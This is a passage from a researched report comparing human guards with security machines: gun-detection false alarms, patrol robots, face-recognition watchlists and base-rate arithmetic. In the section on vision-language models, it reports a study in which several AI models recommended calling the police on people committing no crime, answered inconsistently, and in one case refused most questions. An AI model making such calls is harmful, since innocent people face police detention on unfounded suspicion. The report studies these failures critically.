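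Lawyers for the bereaved families asked whether the companies had put people at risk to save money. Saunders found that they had failed to take necessary steps, some of which would have cost money, but he did not find that they had deliberately compromised safety. When an SMG manager warned that cutting staff would reduce security, the cuts did not go ahead. A contractor can provide too little training without deciding to trade safety for profit, perhaps because it never checks whether the training works.

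The lessons from Manchester and Portland also conflict. Training guards to confront people sooner might have saved lives in Manchester, but in Portland, Gimbel already confronted people far too quickly. Both sites would have been safer if guards had found it easy to hand a problem to someone else. Lawler needed a supervisor he could reach without fear of looking foolish, and Gimbel could have written down the truck's number plate and called the police.

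### Causes that machines could share

Unclear rules would cause trouble for machines too. A patrol robot whose route left out the mezzanine would miss it every night, while a curious human guard might occasionally go up anyway. But someone has to map a robot's route before it can patrol, and the client can check the map. Such a check might have exposed a disagreement that SMG and Showsec failed to notice for at least two years.

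People may also wrongly assume that someone else is watching. The operator at Manchester assumed that people in another room were, and an operator could just as easily rely on software to raise an alert. Adding software to SMG's cameras also would not have revealed the man, because he was hiding in their blind spot.

Better detection doesn't help when a correct judgement fails to reach the right person. The principal of Kenwood High School missed the cancellation of a gun alert. In Manchester, a member of the public correctly suspected a bomber, but his warning reached only two teenage guards.

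Clients can also deploy machines too early. The Gaza contractors described guards who started work with untested weapons and no rules. A school that switches on gun-detection software before its staff know how to respond to an alert makes a similar mistake, though the immediate danger is much smaller.

Weak penalties for harming people may be a bigger problem with machines than with guards. Blackwater could at least dismiss a guard who shot someone. The threat of dismissal can't deter a robot, so penalties can only influence the companies and people behind it. A client that depends on its supplier as much as the State Department depended on Blackwater may be unwilling to impose them.

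Emotion and drunkenness also contributed in these cases. Lawler was afraid of what people would think of him, Grabhorn thought that ego led to Nelson's death, and the armourer in Baghdad was drunk. The evidence doesn't show a clear role for fatigue in these four cases, though it plausibly causes mistakes on long shifts. Machines have a real advantage here because they don't get angry or drunk, and a robot in front of Nelson's truck would have had no life of its own to defend.

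Machines only partly solve these problems, however, because people still make many of the decisions. A remote operator is safe from the truck but can still lose patience with someone who argues, or hesitate to raise an alarm that might prove embarrassing. Machines also lack some useful human qualities. Several members of the public thought the man on the mezzanine looked out of place, and Wild was worried enough to walk up and ask him about his bag.

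### What case reports cannot show

These four disasters, in three countries and Gaza, show how guards come to harm people, but not how often it happens, and they are almost no guide to what most guards do on an ordinary day. Investigators and journalists looked closely at them because people had died or insiders had come forward. Less serious harm, such as a guard twisting someone's arm in a car park, rarely leads to a public inquiry.

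Even the Blackwater figures do not give a rate of abuse, because the House committee's staff did not count the missions on which nobody fired or judge how many of the shootings were unjustified. From January 2005 to April 2007, Blackwater's guards fired in 168 incidents, compared with 102 for DynCorp and 36 for Triple Canopy, the other two companies that protected American diplomats in Iraq. But under the contract that began in 2006, Blackwater worked in Baghdad and Al-Hillah while the others covered different cities, so some of the difference may reflect more missions or more dangerous streets. Over that period, Triple Canopy's guards fired first in 83 per cent of their incidents and Blackwater's in 85 per cent.

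Case reports also make causes look more certain than they are. Investigators usually find many faults after a disaster, but they seldom look as hard at places where nothing happened, many of which may have had the same faults. Showsec employed about 4,000 casual workers, and others had probably rushed through the terrorism course and then worked at concerts that ended safely. Saunders said only that it was "possible" that better training would have made Agha or Lawler act more decisively. To measure the effect of training, researchers would need to compare similar guards who had and hadn't received it.

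Complaints from the public could reveal some of the harm guards do, but only if someone collects and reads them. In downtown Portland, businesses pay for extra security across 213 blocks, and some of the guards carry guns. The organisation that runs the scheme was supposed to keep reports on complaints about its guards. According to Ellis, city auditors found in 2020 that the city had never reviewed them.

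## How cameras and software decide that someone is a threat

Christopher Wild suspected the Manchester bomber because the man seemed to be hiding and wouldn't explain his bag. Most security software uses much narrower criteria. Gun-detection programs such as Omnilert's search for objects that look like firearms, so they can raise the same alert for a gunman, an actor with a prop gun in a school play or a boy holding a snack. Some newer systems use AI models that can describe what people are doing and assess whether it is suspicious, which is closer to what Wild did.

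### From a camera frame to a message

A camera produces a stream of still images, called frames. The software finds the objects in each frame and labels each one as, for example, a dog, human or gun, as Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* explains. Developers train the software on example pictures. ZeroEyes, a Pennsylvania company, used images of more than 100 types of firearm, according to Jacobs in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*.

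The software also produces a confidence score, a number indicating how strongly the object resembles a gun. If the score reaches a preset threshold, the software sends the image to a human reviewer; otherwise, nobody sees it. At ZeroEyes, the reviewers' screens stay blank until the software finds something.

The alert at Kenwood High School went through all these steps and ended with police detaining four teenagers at gunpoint. Taki Allen was holding a crisp packet at an angle near his hip, and it stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Maryland's education inspector general concluded that the position and angle of his hand triggered the alert, The Baltimore Banner reports, while a company spokesperson also blamed the lighting on the packet. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports that, according to the students' legal complaint, the software gave the image a score of 90 per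 cent.

Omnilert's monitoring staff then reviewed the image and approved it. A spokesperson said that the image "closely resembled a gun" and that the company forwarded it within seconds, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. The alert went to five people in the school system and ten in the police department. The district's safety staff either validate an alert and notify the police or cancel it. At Kenwood, they recognised the crisps and cancelled the alert.

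Two groups of trained people looked at much the same pictures and reached opposite conclusions. The reviewers who were wrong had spent only seconds looking, which may partly explain the difference.

### Where to set the threshold

Omnilert told WMAR-2 News (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*) that it sends people "anything that could be a firearm", because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. In practice this means setting a low threshold for flagging an object. Lowering the threshold catches more guns but also flags more phones, umbrellas and crisp packets, and raising it does the opposite. Better software or sharper cameras can reduce both missed guns and false alarms.

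The share of alerts that are real depends on three quantities. The base rate, p, is how common real threats are among everything the software examines. The detection rate, s, is the share of real threats that it flags, and the false positive rate, f, is the share of harmless things that it flags. Then:

share of alerts that are real = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

The top of the fraction is the number of real threats the software catches, and the bottom is that number plus the number of harmless things it flags by mistake. When threats are very rare, almost everything the software examines is harmless, so even a tiny false alarm rate f produces far more false alerts than real ones.

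Suppose that a district's cameras record 100 million objects in people's hands and that 100 of them are guns, a base rate of one in a million. These invented figures show what three different thresholds might do:

| Threshold | Guns flagged (s) | Harmless objects flagged (f) | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
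| Middle | 95% | 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| High | 80% | 1 in 100,000 | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |

At the high threshold, the software correctly identifies 99.999 per cent of harmless objects as harmless, but more than nine in ten alerts are still false. It also misses 20 guns, compared with one at the low threshold. At the middle threshold, finding every gun would raise the share of real alerts only from 0.94 to 0.99 per cent.

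The base rate also explains why a score of 90 per cent needn't mean a 90 per cent chance of a gun. If a developer tunes the scores on a set of pictures, half of which show guns, a picture that scores 90 per cent is nine times as likely to come from the half with guns as from the half without. In a school where one object in a million is a gun, the same picture implies a chance of only about nine in a million. Nobody has published how Omnilert tunes its scores, so this example shows how large the error could be but doesn't correct the Kenwood score.

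A low threshold can still make sense. If missing a gun is M times as bad as a false alert, an alert is worth raising whenever the true chance of a gun exceeds 1/(1 + M). With M at 10,000, that chance is about 0.01 per cent. But M depends on who gets the alert, because a false alert takes up a few seconds of an Omnilert reviewer's time but can get a teenager killed if it goes to armed police. Omnilert's argument therefore justifies sending doubtful images to a reviewer, but the reviewer should require much stronger evidence before passing them on.

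### What the Baltimore County figures mean

The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 per cent of the objects its software flagged (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). Of the alerts forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 per cent required notifying the police. If both figures cover the same period, 10,000 initial flags would lead to about 400 forwarded alerts, of which fewer than four would require notifying the police.

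The reviewers remove 96 per cent of the flags. This makes any real threats up to 25 times as common among the flags that remain, provided the reviewers don't discard a real gun.

The inspector general's figure measures how often an alert warranted a call to the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports it as a finding that 99 per cent of alerts were false positives, and the students' lawsuit makes a similar allegation. But some of the alerts that didn't warrant a call were about replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Software that flags a replica has worked as intended, and Omnilert offers an online demonstration in which people can hold a "real-looking toy gun" up to a webcam. An alert about an armed police officer walking past a camera would presumably also be a correct detection that required no call.

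To find the misidentification rate, someone would have to review the alerts and record what each object was. Counting the calls to police wouldn't give the rate, because false alarms also prompted some of those calls. In November 2025, a month after Kenwood, police searched Parkville High School after an Omnilert warning and found no threat, according to CBS News' *AI gun detection system triggers false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

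The figures also don't measure f, since that would require knowing how many harmless objects the software examined and ignored. They give no information about s, because a gun that the software misses produces no alert to count.

The cost per camera also depends on how many cameras the district has. Campus Security Today's *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* (2023) reported 7,000 when the district announced the system, and the district has since said it has more than 7,000. The Banner cites the inspector general's report of November 2025 for a figure of 9,500. The higher number is probably more accurate for recent years, since it comes from a later, outside investigation. Both figures may be right, because the district could have added cameras. With 7,000 cameras, the contract would cost about $124 per camera a year instead of $91.

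Lon Engel, a lawyer for the students, told WMAR-2 News that the county gets 12 false positives a day. If he means alerts that reached the district, that is about 8,800 in two years, which is consistent with the "thousands" the Banner reported. Across 9,500 cameras, that is roughly one false alert per camera every two years. Even at that very low rate, the district's staff would have to rule out a dozen supposed guns every day.

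The inspector general also concluded that the software showed no bias, reasoning that it examines a moving object and does not consider race or gender. Allen's grandfather still believes that race played a part. The inspector general's reasoning does not rule out bias, because software that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about some groups than others, for example if lighting or clothing affects them differently. Comparing false positive rates between groups would show whether this happens.

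### A gun out of view and a clarinet

On 22 January 2025 a 17-year-old student fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing a 16-year-old girl and wounding another student before killing himself. Omnilert's software was running at the school but raised no alert before the shooting. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* reports that Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said the gun had not been visible and that this was "not a case of the firearm not being recognized by the system".

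Omnilert later told Undark that there were cameras at the location, but that the gunman did not brandish the weapon in view of any camera "running visual gun detection". The company has since recommended that schools turn on the software for every eligible camera. So the software may have missed the gun at Antioch partly because of the choice of which cameras ran it, and a client can check that in advance.

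Antioch also shows that a detection rate from a laboratory can mislead a school. To describe real protection, s must include the chance that a working camera captures the gun clearly and in time. Suppose the software recognises 95 per cent of the guns that appear clearly on camera, but only 30 per cent of gunmen show their weapon to a suitable camera before they shoot. Then s is about 28 per cent. The 30 per cent is invented, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of the real figure. Fraser has argued that in most incidents, including the school shootings at Uvalde and Sandy Hook, the gunman was outside and visible on camera. A survivor of the Antioch shooting is suing Omnilert, alleging that it failed to disclose such limits adequately.

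Even a timely alert may not help much. David Riedman, who maintains a database of American school shootings, told Ars Technica that he had "never seen a school shooting where there was a lack of notification". An alert a minute before the first shot could save lives. But if a shooting lasts 17 seconds, an alert sent when someone draws a gun leaves almost no time to act.

The opposite mistake happened at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, where ZeroEyes' software flagged a student carrying a clarinet. ZeroEyes' analysts are supposed to confirm that an image shows a gun before they notify anyone. They approved this one, and the school went into lockdown. The principal told parents there had been no threat, but asked them to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, which suggests that the student may have been holding the clarinet like a gun. Human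 review may not catch the software's errors, because an object the software misclassifies as a gun may well look like one to a person.

### How little independent testing there is

The school district in Oviedo pays $250,000 for its ZeroEyes subscription and has declined to say whether the system has ever stopped a real threat. ZeroEyes has published little about its accuracy or false positives, and Jacobs reports that few independent evaluations exist. The company told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 "fake and real guns". It is hard to judge the system from that total without knowing how many of the guns were real, how many alerts were false and how many guns it missed.

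Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that gun-detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that "we don't know yet how successful or valid" they are in the real world. Undark found little or no empirical evidence that AI systems have prevented a shooting in a real setting such as a school. School shootings are so rare that prevention would be hard to show even if the software worked. But a school could test the detection rate more easily, by having someone carry a replica gun past its cameras when the building is empty.

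Clients should also ask who paid for a test. Evolv, a Massachusetts company, sells walk-through scanners designed to find concealed weapons. According to Louisville Public Media (2023), Evolv paid for a report that praised the scanners' ability to detect knives and tried to pass it off as "fully independent". In 2022 a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife through Evolv's scanners in a backpack and later, police say, attacked a classmate with it. In a 2024 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection agency, Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let schools cancel their contracts.

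Baltimore City's school district, which is separate from Baltimore County's, uses Evolv's scanners in 27 high schools. Students make about 14,000 entries each morning and about 30 per cent of these trigger an alert, school officials said in CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. Nearly all of the roughly 4,200 daily alerts are for things like laptops and drink containers. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and a single BB gun in part of the next. They may be deterring students from bringing weapons, as the district's chief of staff suggested, but the result would look the same if hardly anyone had been bringing weapons anyway, or if the scanners were missing them. Evolv's scanners have caught weapons elsewhere, including a loaded gun in a student's backpack in January 2025.

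### Models that judge behaviour

A vision-language model answers written questions about pictures in words. A security provider could ask one whether a visitor looks suspicious or whether to call the police, without training it on examples of either. This makes the models far more flexible than gun-detection software, but it also lets providers use them for decisions where no label for a picture can be correct.

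In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, which were then among the best models. They used 928 short videos, each showing one person, that owners of Amazon's Ring home cameras had shared publicly in 2019. Paid annotators recorded what happened in each video, and 39 per cent showed a theft or a break-in. The researchers gave each model up to ten frames per video, described the subject as "an unfamiliar person near someone's home" and asked separately, three times each, whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police.

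When asked whether a crime was happening, Gemini never answered yes, GPT-4 did so in 0.5 per cent of the cases it answered, and Claude in about 12 per cent. But Gemini and Claude recommended calling the police in about 45 per cent of cases, and GPT-4 in 20 per cent. In one video, a visitor stood at a door and waited for someone to answer. GPT-4 identified no crime, but when asked about the police, it recommended calling them because the visitor might be stealing mail. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey of the field, uses this case as an example of inconsistent norms.

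These two answers don't strictly contradict each other, since people can have good reason to call the police before a crime has happened. The more damaging result is that GPT-4 recommended calling the police for 11.9 per cent of the videos in which the annotators saw no crime, Gemini for 38.5 per cent and Claude for 43.0 per cent. The GPT-4 figure deserves less weight because the model refused to answer the police question about 80 per cent of the time.

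The published counts imply that Gemini recommended calling the police in about 58 per cent of the videos that showed a crime, and Claude in about 47 per cent. If one visitor in 1,000 were committing a crime, then by the base-rate formula about 0.15 per cent of Gemini's recommendations and 0.11 per cent of Claude's would involve a real crime, compared with 0.1 per cent of visitors picked at random. False positives would probably be less common in everyday use, because people tend to share videos that worried them rather than videos of routine visitors such as the postman.

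The models also disagreed with one another on 30 to 77 per cent of videos, depending on the pair. All three were more likely to recommend calling the police at night. There was little sign that a subject's darker skin made a recommendation more likely. Although the models were not given the videos' locations, GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police in areas with more white residents, after adjustment for the activity and other factors. But the evidence is mixed. Among videos with no crime, the raw rates did not differ significantly between majority-white areas and others, and when a crime did occur, Gemini recommended calling the police more often in majority-white areas.

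All three models are long out of date, so a client can't use their results to predict how a current one would behave. Nobody appears to have published the same test on current models. *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (2025) tests how well models sort clips into 14 classes, such as burglary, fighting and "normal", but doesn't ask them to decide what anyone should do about the clips. *VESSI* (2026) uses four models in a system that analyses surveillance images and evaluates threats, and notes that such models remain underexplored in high-stakes, real-world surveillance.

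The most useful recent measurements are in *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026), although they concern police body cameras. Mustafa and Husain tested three 2026 models and their own system, which uses GPT-5, on 27 British recordings totalling 118 minutes. Each system had to list events such as handcuffing or a stop and search, give their times and transcribe the speech. Their own system did best on most measures. It scored 63.1 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of reported events that are correct with the share of actual events that the system finds. However, 13.6 per cent of the events it reported had no support in the recording, and it attributed 27.7 per cent of the utterances to the wrong speaker.

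The test was small and used dramatic, often edited footage that the models might have seen in training. Footage from a fixed camera in a quiet lobby could be easier to describe, though it would usually show people from further away and without sound. Still, if a remote operator read such descriptions instead of watching the video, about one in seven of the reported events would be unsupported by the footage. Mustafa and Husain's system gives a time interval for each event so that a reviewer can check it, but they have not yet tested how well reviewers do this.

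## How robots patrol, and what their patrols achieve

Fixed cameras have blind spots, like the mezzanine where the Manchester bomber sat. A patrol robot can cover such places by moving its cameras around a site, though a wheeled one could not have climbed the stairs to that mezzanine. To patrol without a driver, a robot has to track its position, follow a route, avoid people and return to its charger.

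### From map to patrol

*Harness Robotic OS* (Yan, Heng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Argos, a four-legged robot, patrols a residential estate for hazards such as blocked fire passages, standing water and exposed wiring. Most of the paper's authors work for Country Garden Services, a property-management company.

During setup, the robot collects readings from motion sensors and a lidar, a scanner that measures distances with laser light. Software combines these readings into a three-dimensional map. On later patrols, the software locates the robot by matching each new scan to the map. If the robot loses track of its position or restarts, it must locate itself on the map again before it moves.

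One program plans a route through a list of stops, and another continually adjusts the robot's path to avoid obstacles. The lidar can miss low or thin objects, so a pair of cameras also measures depth close to the robot.

The robot takes pictures in every direction at each planned stop, and a vision-language model describes any hazard it finds in them. The software adds the time and place and sends an alert to staff, who review it. The model doesn't control the robot's movements, so a wrong answer can waste staff time but can't make the robot hit a pedestrian. Each picture also has a position on the map, so the software can compare the same spot across patrols.

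In tests on the estate, Argos reached all its stops, located itself outdoors to within 10 centimetres and responded to obstacles in under 200 milliseconds. A robot moving at three miles an hour covers about 27 centimetres in that time. Argos also detected between 85 and 95 per cent of representative hazards. These are good results, but they come from the robot's developers and a single site.

A site also changes after the robot has mapped it. *Predictive and adaptive maps for long-term visual navigation in changing environments* (2026) explains that errors from noisy sensors and from changes in the surroundings build up in a map and make navigation less reliable. It compares ways of updating the map while the robot works and gives an example in which an updated map matched the robot's view at more points than an unchanged one did.

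When a shopping centre moves its kiosks or puts up a Christmas display, either the robot or staff must update the robot's map. If the robot does this automatically, its software may learn to treat new objects as part of the scenery and stop reporting them, including those a guard should notice, such as a bag that wasn't there the day before.

Recharging is less of a problem. The Knightscope K5 recharges itself, according to *Security robot comes to downtown Hayward*, the City of Hayward's description of its trial of the robot in a California parking garage. Salem, Oregon, covered a 15-hour shift by rotating two smaller robots from Daxbot and keeping a third as a spare.

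Robots also have to send video to someone. In Salem, live monitoring began only when a robot detected a person, according to the City of Salem's *Security Robot to Launch at Pringle Parkade* (2026). This saves a lot of labour, because most of a garage is empty for most of the night. But if the software misses a man lying behind a car, no operator is watching when the robot drives past him.

### What goes wrong in crowds

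Crowds are harder for a robot to navigate than furniture because people react to it. Conventional software calculates which speeds and directions would avoid everyone nearby. In a dense crowd, there may be no safe option, so the robot stops, which engineers call the freezing robot problem. Software that learns by trial and error in simulation can avoid some of this freezing, but a robot using it may hit people in crowds denser than those it trained on.

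Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, tried to fix both faults. They trained a program among 11 to 16 simulated pedestrians in a square three metres across, then tested it with up to 21. It reached its goal in more than 99 per cent of runs, but collided in about one in seven. It reached the goal without a collision in 86 per cent of runs, more than 60 percentage points above the other learning-based methods they tested.

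Twenty-one people in nine square metres is an extreme crowd, so a robot would do better in an ordinary corridor. But developers have often tested their methods in spaces much emptier than a busy station. Of the ten earlier methods that Zhang and colleagues list, six were tested with at most one pedestrian per ten square metres.

Robots can cause trouble for passengers without hitting anyone. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed two cleaning robots for six hours at a large European airport. One robot stopped in the path of a mother and child. They waited, then walked around it, but it set off again across their new path, and the mother had to pull the child clear. A robot also drove into a café queue. People shuffled aside to let it through, but it turned and went around them. At a gate, passengers leaving a plane surrounded a robot, and a supervisor had to drive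 it away.

Brown and colleagues chose interesting clips, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens. But the clips do illustrate why robots need to do more than avoid collisions. A person who sees someone step left will usually leave them room on that side, while these robots moved as if the passengers' adjustments meant nothing.

The airport's cleaners prefer to run their robots at night, when the gates are quieter. An empty garage at 3 a.m. is also much easier for a security robot to patrol than a crowded place, but the robot can't always wait for the crowd to leave, because the client may want it to watch the crowd.

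### Collisions and safety standards

The best-known injury happened on 7 July 2016 at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California, when a 300-pound K5 robot collided with 16-month-old Harwin Cheng. His mother, Tiffany, said the robot hit his head, knocked him face down and kept moving (Crowe, 2016, *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*). It ran over his right foot, which swelled, and scraped his leg.

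Knightscope (2016) gave a different account. It said the boy ran towards the robot, the robot veered left to avoid him, and he then ran backwards into its front corner. The robot stopped and the boy fell. It resumed its patrol once his family had picked him up and the path was clear. The company apologised for what it called a "freakish accident". KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident* reports that the company also said the robot's video did not show it knocking the boy down. The shopping centre took its two robots off patrol.

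The two accounts disagree about whether the robot stopped, and an outsider would need the footage to settle it. Knightscope itself reported that the robot's sensors registered no vibration and that its motors didn't signal the fault they normally would on meeting an obstacle. This is worrying because, even if the robot moved exactly as the company said, its contact sensors failed to register a collision that hurt a child.

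Knightscope added that its K5s had driven over 25,000 miles in more than 35,000 hours without any other reported incident. The boy's parents said a guard had told them that the robot hurt another child days earlier, but this is second-hand. By the company's count, there was one injury in 35,000 hours, or about one for every four years of round-the-clock patrol by one robot. At that rate, a fleet of 50 would injure about a dozen people a year. But a rate based on a single event is very uncertain, and the true one could plausibly be 40 times lower or more than five times higher.

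Robots can also damage themselves. In 2017 a K5 fell into a fountain at an office complex in Washington, D.C. If it had fallen down a staircase instead, it could have landed on someone at the bottom.

Safety standards address some of these hazards. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, an international standard for personal care robots, covers robots that fetch things, carry people or assist their movements. It excludes robots for military or "public force" use, which would leave out a police robot. A private patrol robot doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories it covers. ISO has drafted a successor for service robots generally, so a client should ask which edition a supplier has tested against. UL 3300, a North American standard, covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. Compliance with these standards is voluntary unless a law or contract requires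 it.

The European Union's binding Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. Where relevant, makers of autonomous mobile machines will have to let a supervisor remotely receive information from the machine and stop it. A remote stop wouldn't have helped much in Palo Alto, where the whole incident lasted a few seconds. A client worried about children could get more from a simple test, such as pushing a child-sized dummy backwards into the robot's front corner and checking whether the robot stops and reports the contact.

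### Why patrols ended

Few injuries are publicly known, and clients have mostly dropped robots for other reasons. In August 2026 the non-profit newsroom Proof News published an investigation with 404 Media that found at least 21 deployments of security robots in the United States since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. Knightscope had the most contracts and most of the cancellations.

These figures don't give a failure rate. The investigation probably missed many deployments, since Knightscope alone had 23 customers and 52 machines in June 2020, according to company figures quoted by IPVM, a security industry publication. The cancellation of a mayor's robot is also more likely to make the news than a warehouse renewing its robot lease. Some deployments have lasted for years. Gothamist reports that by late 2023, K5s had patrolled LeFrak City, an apartment complex in Queens, New York, for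 six years.

The reasons for ending patrols vary widely and matter more than the number ended. The clearest technical failure was San Antonio airport's month-long test of a robot that responded to door alarms. It was meant to let command centre staff check the badge of whoever had opened a door. The robot operated in secured areas away from the public, which the airport's director contrasted with the trial in New York. Even there, it had trouble scanning badges, communicating and finding its way, and it responded inefficiently to alarms. Fox News also reported faults in its camera focus and its live video and audio. Because the job was so specific, a month was enough to show that the robot couldn't do it.

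The robot in the Times Square subway station barely got a proper test. It couldn't climb stairs, and two months into the trial the police said it was still learning its way around. When a Gothamist reporter pressed its help button, the dispatcher couldn't hear anything. A security officer at the station said the police would "never let it do anything" and that it rarely left its charger, according to Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot*. Police escorted it partly to stop people vandalising it. When the pilot expired in early 2024, the robot had reportedly been in storage since December. Knightscope disputed reports that the police had retired it for good.

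A robot patrolled the Rock Cress Parking Garage in Dublin, Ohio, from 25 July 2025 to 12 May 2026. In that time it identified no criminal incidents and led to no tickets or arrests, and the city decided that it "did not fully meet our operational needs". 404 Media places the robot in a downtown park, but Vugrincic (2026) photographed it in the garage. *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year*, Vugrincic's article, explains that the city paid for a second robot to patrol Riverside Crossing Park but never deployed it.

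Three Daxbots started work on 2 February 2026 at the Pringle Parkade, a downtown garage in Salem. The city wanted to reduce reckless driving, trespassing and partying, which speed bumps had not stopped. It chose robots partly because they cost about a third as much as guards. In the first weeks, Daxbot's operators made no calls to the police or the city's security company, according to Salem Reporter's *City tests security robots in Salem parking garage*. The trial ended in April, and the city's spokesperson said there was no more funding for robot security.

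Only San Antonio reported that a robot had failed at a defined task. Salem ran out of money for its robots, New York kept its robot under escort, and Dublin didn't say which of its needs the robot had failed to meet.

### Whether patrols reduce crime

Dublin's robot led to no arrests, which could mean that it deterred thieves or that it had no effect. Fox News reports that the city collected no other performance figures, so nobody can tell which. Comparing thefts from cars before and during the patrol would have helped.

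It would only have been a start, because crime also changes for other reasons. Suppose that a garage had 40 reported crimes in the six months before a robot arrived and 28 in the six months after. That looks like a fall of 30 per cent. If a similar garage without a robot went from 40 to 32 over the same period, the robot's apparent effect is:

(28 − 40) − (32 − 40) = −4

The robot may have prevented four crimes rather than 12. Some of those four might have moved to nearby streets, which criminologists call displacement. If crime in the streets around the robot's garage rose by three more than in those around the other garage, the net reduction is one crime.

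Choosing the garages at random also matters because cities tend to send robots where crime has recently been unusually high, and crime in such places often falls afterwards even without intervention.

A trial in one garage is also far too small to show whether a robot prevents crime. If a garage would normally have ten reported crimes during a trial, a robot that prevented a fifth of them would leave eight, but such a count commonly varies by three in either direction by chance. A study would need about 35 garages with robots and 35 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that effect at the usual level of statistical significance, assuming the crimes are independent of one another.

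A similar trial used human guards. Ariel, Bland and Sutherland (2017), in *Lowering the threshold of effective deterrence*, randomly chose which railway stations in south-west England would receive extra patrols by unarmed guards. Over six months, guards visited those stations 41 per cent more often and spent 29 per cent more time there. Victims reported 16 per cent fewer crimes there than at the other stations. Crimes detected by police rose by 49 per cent in the spots the guards had orders to visit.

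That second result matters for anyone testing robots, because a machine covered in cameras will probably find offences that nobody would otherwise have recorded. Recorded crime could therefore rise even as a site gets safer. Crimes reported by victims are a better measure of safety than the robot's own alerts.

None of the four American pilots offers comparable evidence. A Salem police sergeant told 404 Media that complaints about the garage were "drastically down" after the robots left, but he didn't know whether to credit the robots' lingering influence or traffic-calming devices. Dublin didn't count crimes, and it would have had trouble isolating the pilot's effect if it had, because it also added gate arms and mirrors at Rock Cress after the pilot began, according to the City of Dublin's *Public Safety Technology*. In New York, Popular Science found it unclear whether the robot had any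 meaningful effect on crime. San Antonio's robot was there to answer door alarms, so crime figures would not have shown how well it did its job.

Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told Proof News that visible cameras can sometimes deter crime but that it isn't clear that robots prevent or solve crimes better than people do. He called the robots "a form of security theater, more optics than results".

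The makers say the robots are mainly meant to be seen. Mason Reeves, a salesperson at Daxbot, told Salem Reporter that they should lead to fewer calls to police "in the first place", so a night without incidents would count as a success. It is plausible that robots deter crime, since extra guards seem to do so at railway stations. But people may learn that a robot can't stop them, so a two-month trial could make any deterrence look more lasting than it is.

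Knightscope publishes a list of "wins", including an armed robbery in which its robot recorded the best evidence and the police made an arrest. Such cases show that a robot's video can help solve a crime, but not how many crimes a patrol prevents or whether a fixed camera would have recorded the same thing.

William Santana Li, Knightscope's chief executive, declined to discuss the programmes that had ended with Proof News, but said that technology and people together "can be very powerful". Salem had a similar idea. Its robots would watch the garages so that each guard could cover several of them. To test this idea, a client would have to compare guards working with robots against guards alone, on the same total budget. At Salem's prices, three hours of robot patrol cost about as much as one hour of a guard's time. Knightscope bought a guard company, Event Risk, in 2026, so it could now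 supply both the robots and the guards for such a test.

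## How machines decide who may enter

Machines now do narrower versions of two jobs that door guards do, checking badges and recognizing people who have caused trouble before. An electronic gate checks a person's identity by comparing a live picture of their face with the picture stored for their badge, which engineers call one-to-one matching. A camera above a shop door may instead compare every customer with a watchlist, a stored set of faces that the client wants to find. This one-to-many matching produces false positives far more easily, because the software has to tell each customer apart from everyone on the list.

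### From a photograph to a decision

Both systems start with enrolment, when someone adds a person's picture. The software converts the picture into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face. When a camera captures a new face, the software makes a template of it and calculates how similar the two templates are. If the similarity score reaches a threshold set by the system's owner, the software treats the two pictures as showing the same person. As with gun detection, a higher threshold means fewer false matches but more missed ones.

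A face recognition score is not a probability, and its scale depends on the program. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known public tests of face recognition. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that some developers score faces from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000, and that the meaning of a threshold can change from one version of a program to the next.

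At a staff gate, missed matches cause most of the trouble, since nearly everyone who uses it has a right to enter. In NIST results that Biometric Update reported in March 2026, an algorithm that ranked 112th of more than 350 missed 1.08 per cent of pairs from the same person, at a false match rate of one in a million. With that miss rate, a gate that 5,000 employees used each day would wrongly refuse about 54 of them, though many would get through on a second try. A random stranger with a stolen badge would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting in, but the badge owner's identical twin would have a much better chance.

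Almost nobody who walks past a watchlist system is on the list, so false matches matter more. After an alert, staff have to compare the pictures and decide whether to ignore it, watch the person, ask them to leave or call the police.

### Why longer watchlists produce more false alerts

A visitor who isn't on the list can still resemble any of the people who are, so each extra face on the list adds another chance of a mistake. As a rough rule:

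false alerts per day ≈ visitors × list size × false match rate

A shop with 5,000 visitors a day, 2,000 listed faces and a false match rate of one in a million comparisons should expect 5,000 × 2,000 × 0.000001 = 10 false alerts a day. One innocent visitor in 500 would trigger an alert, even though each comparison is almost always right. If three listed people came in and the software caught them all, only three of the day's 13 alerts would be real. Doubling the list would double the false alerts.

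The rule is an approximation. If m is the false match rate and N the number of faces on the list, the chance that an unlisted visitor matches at least one of them is:

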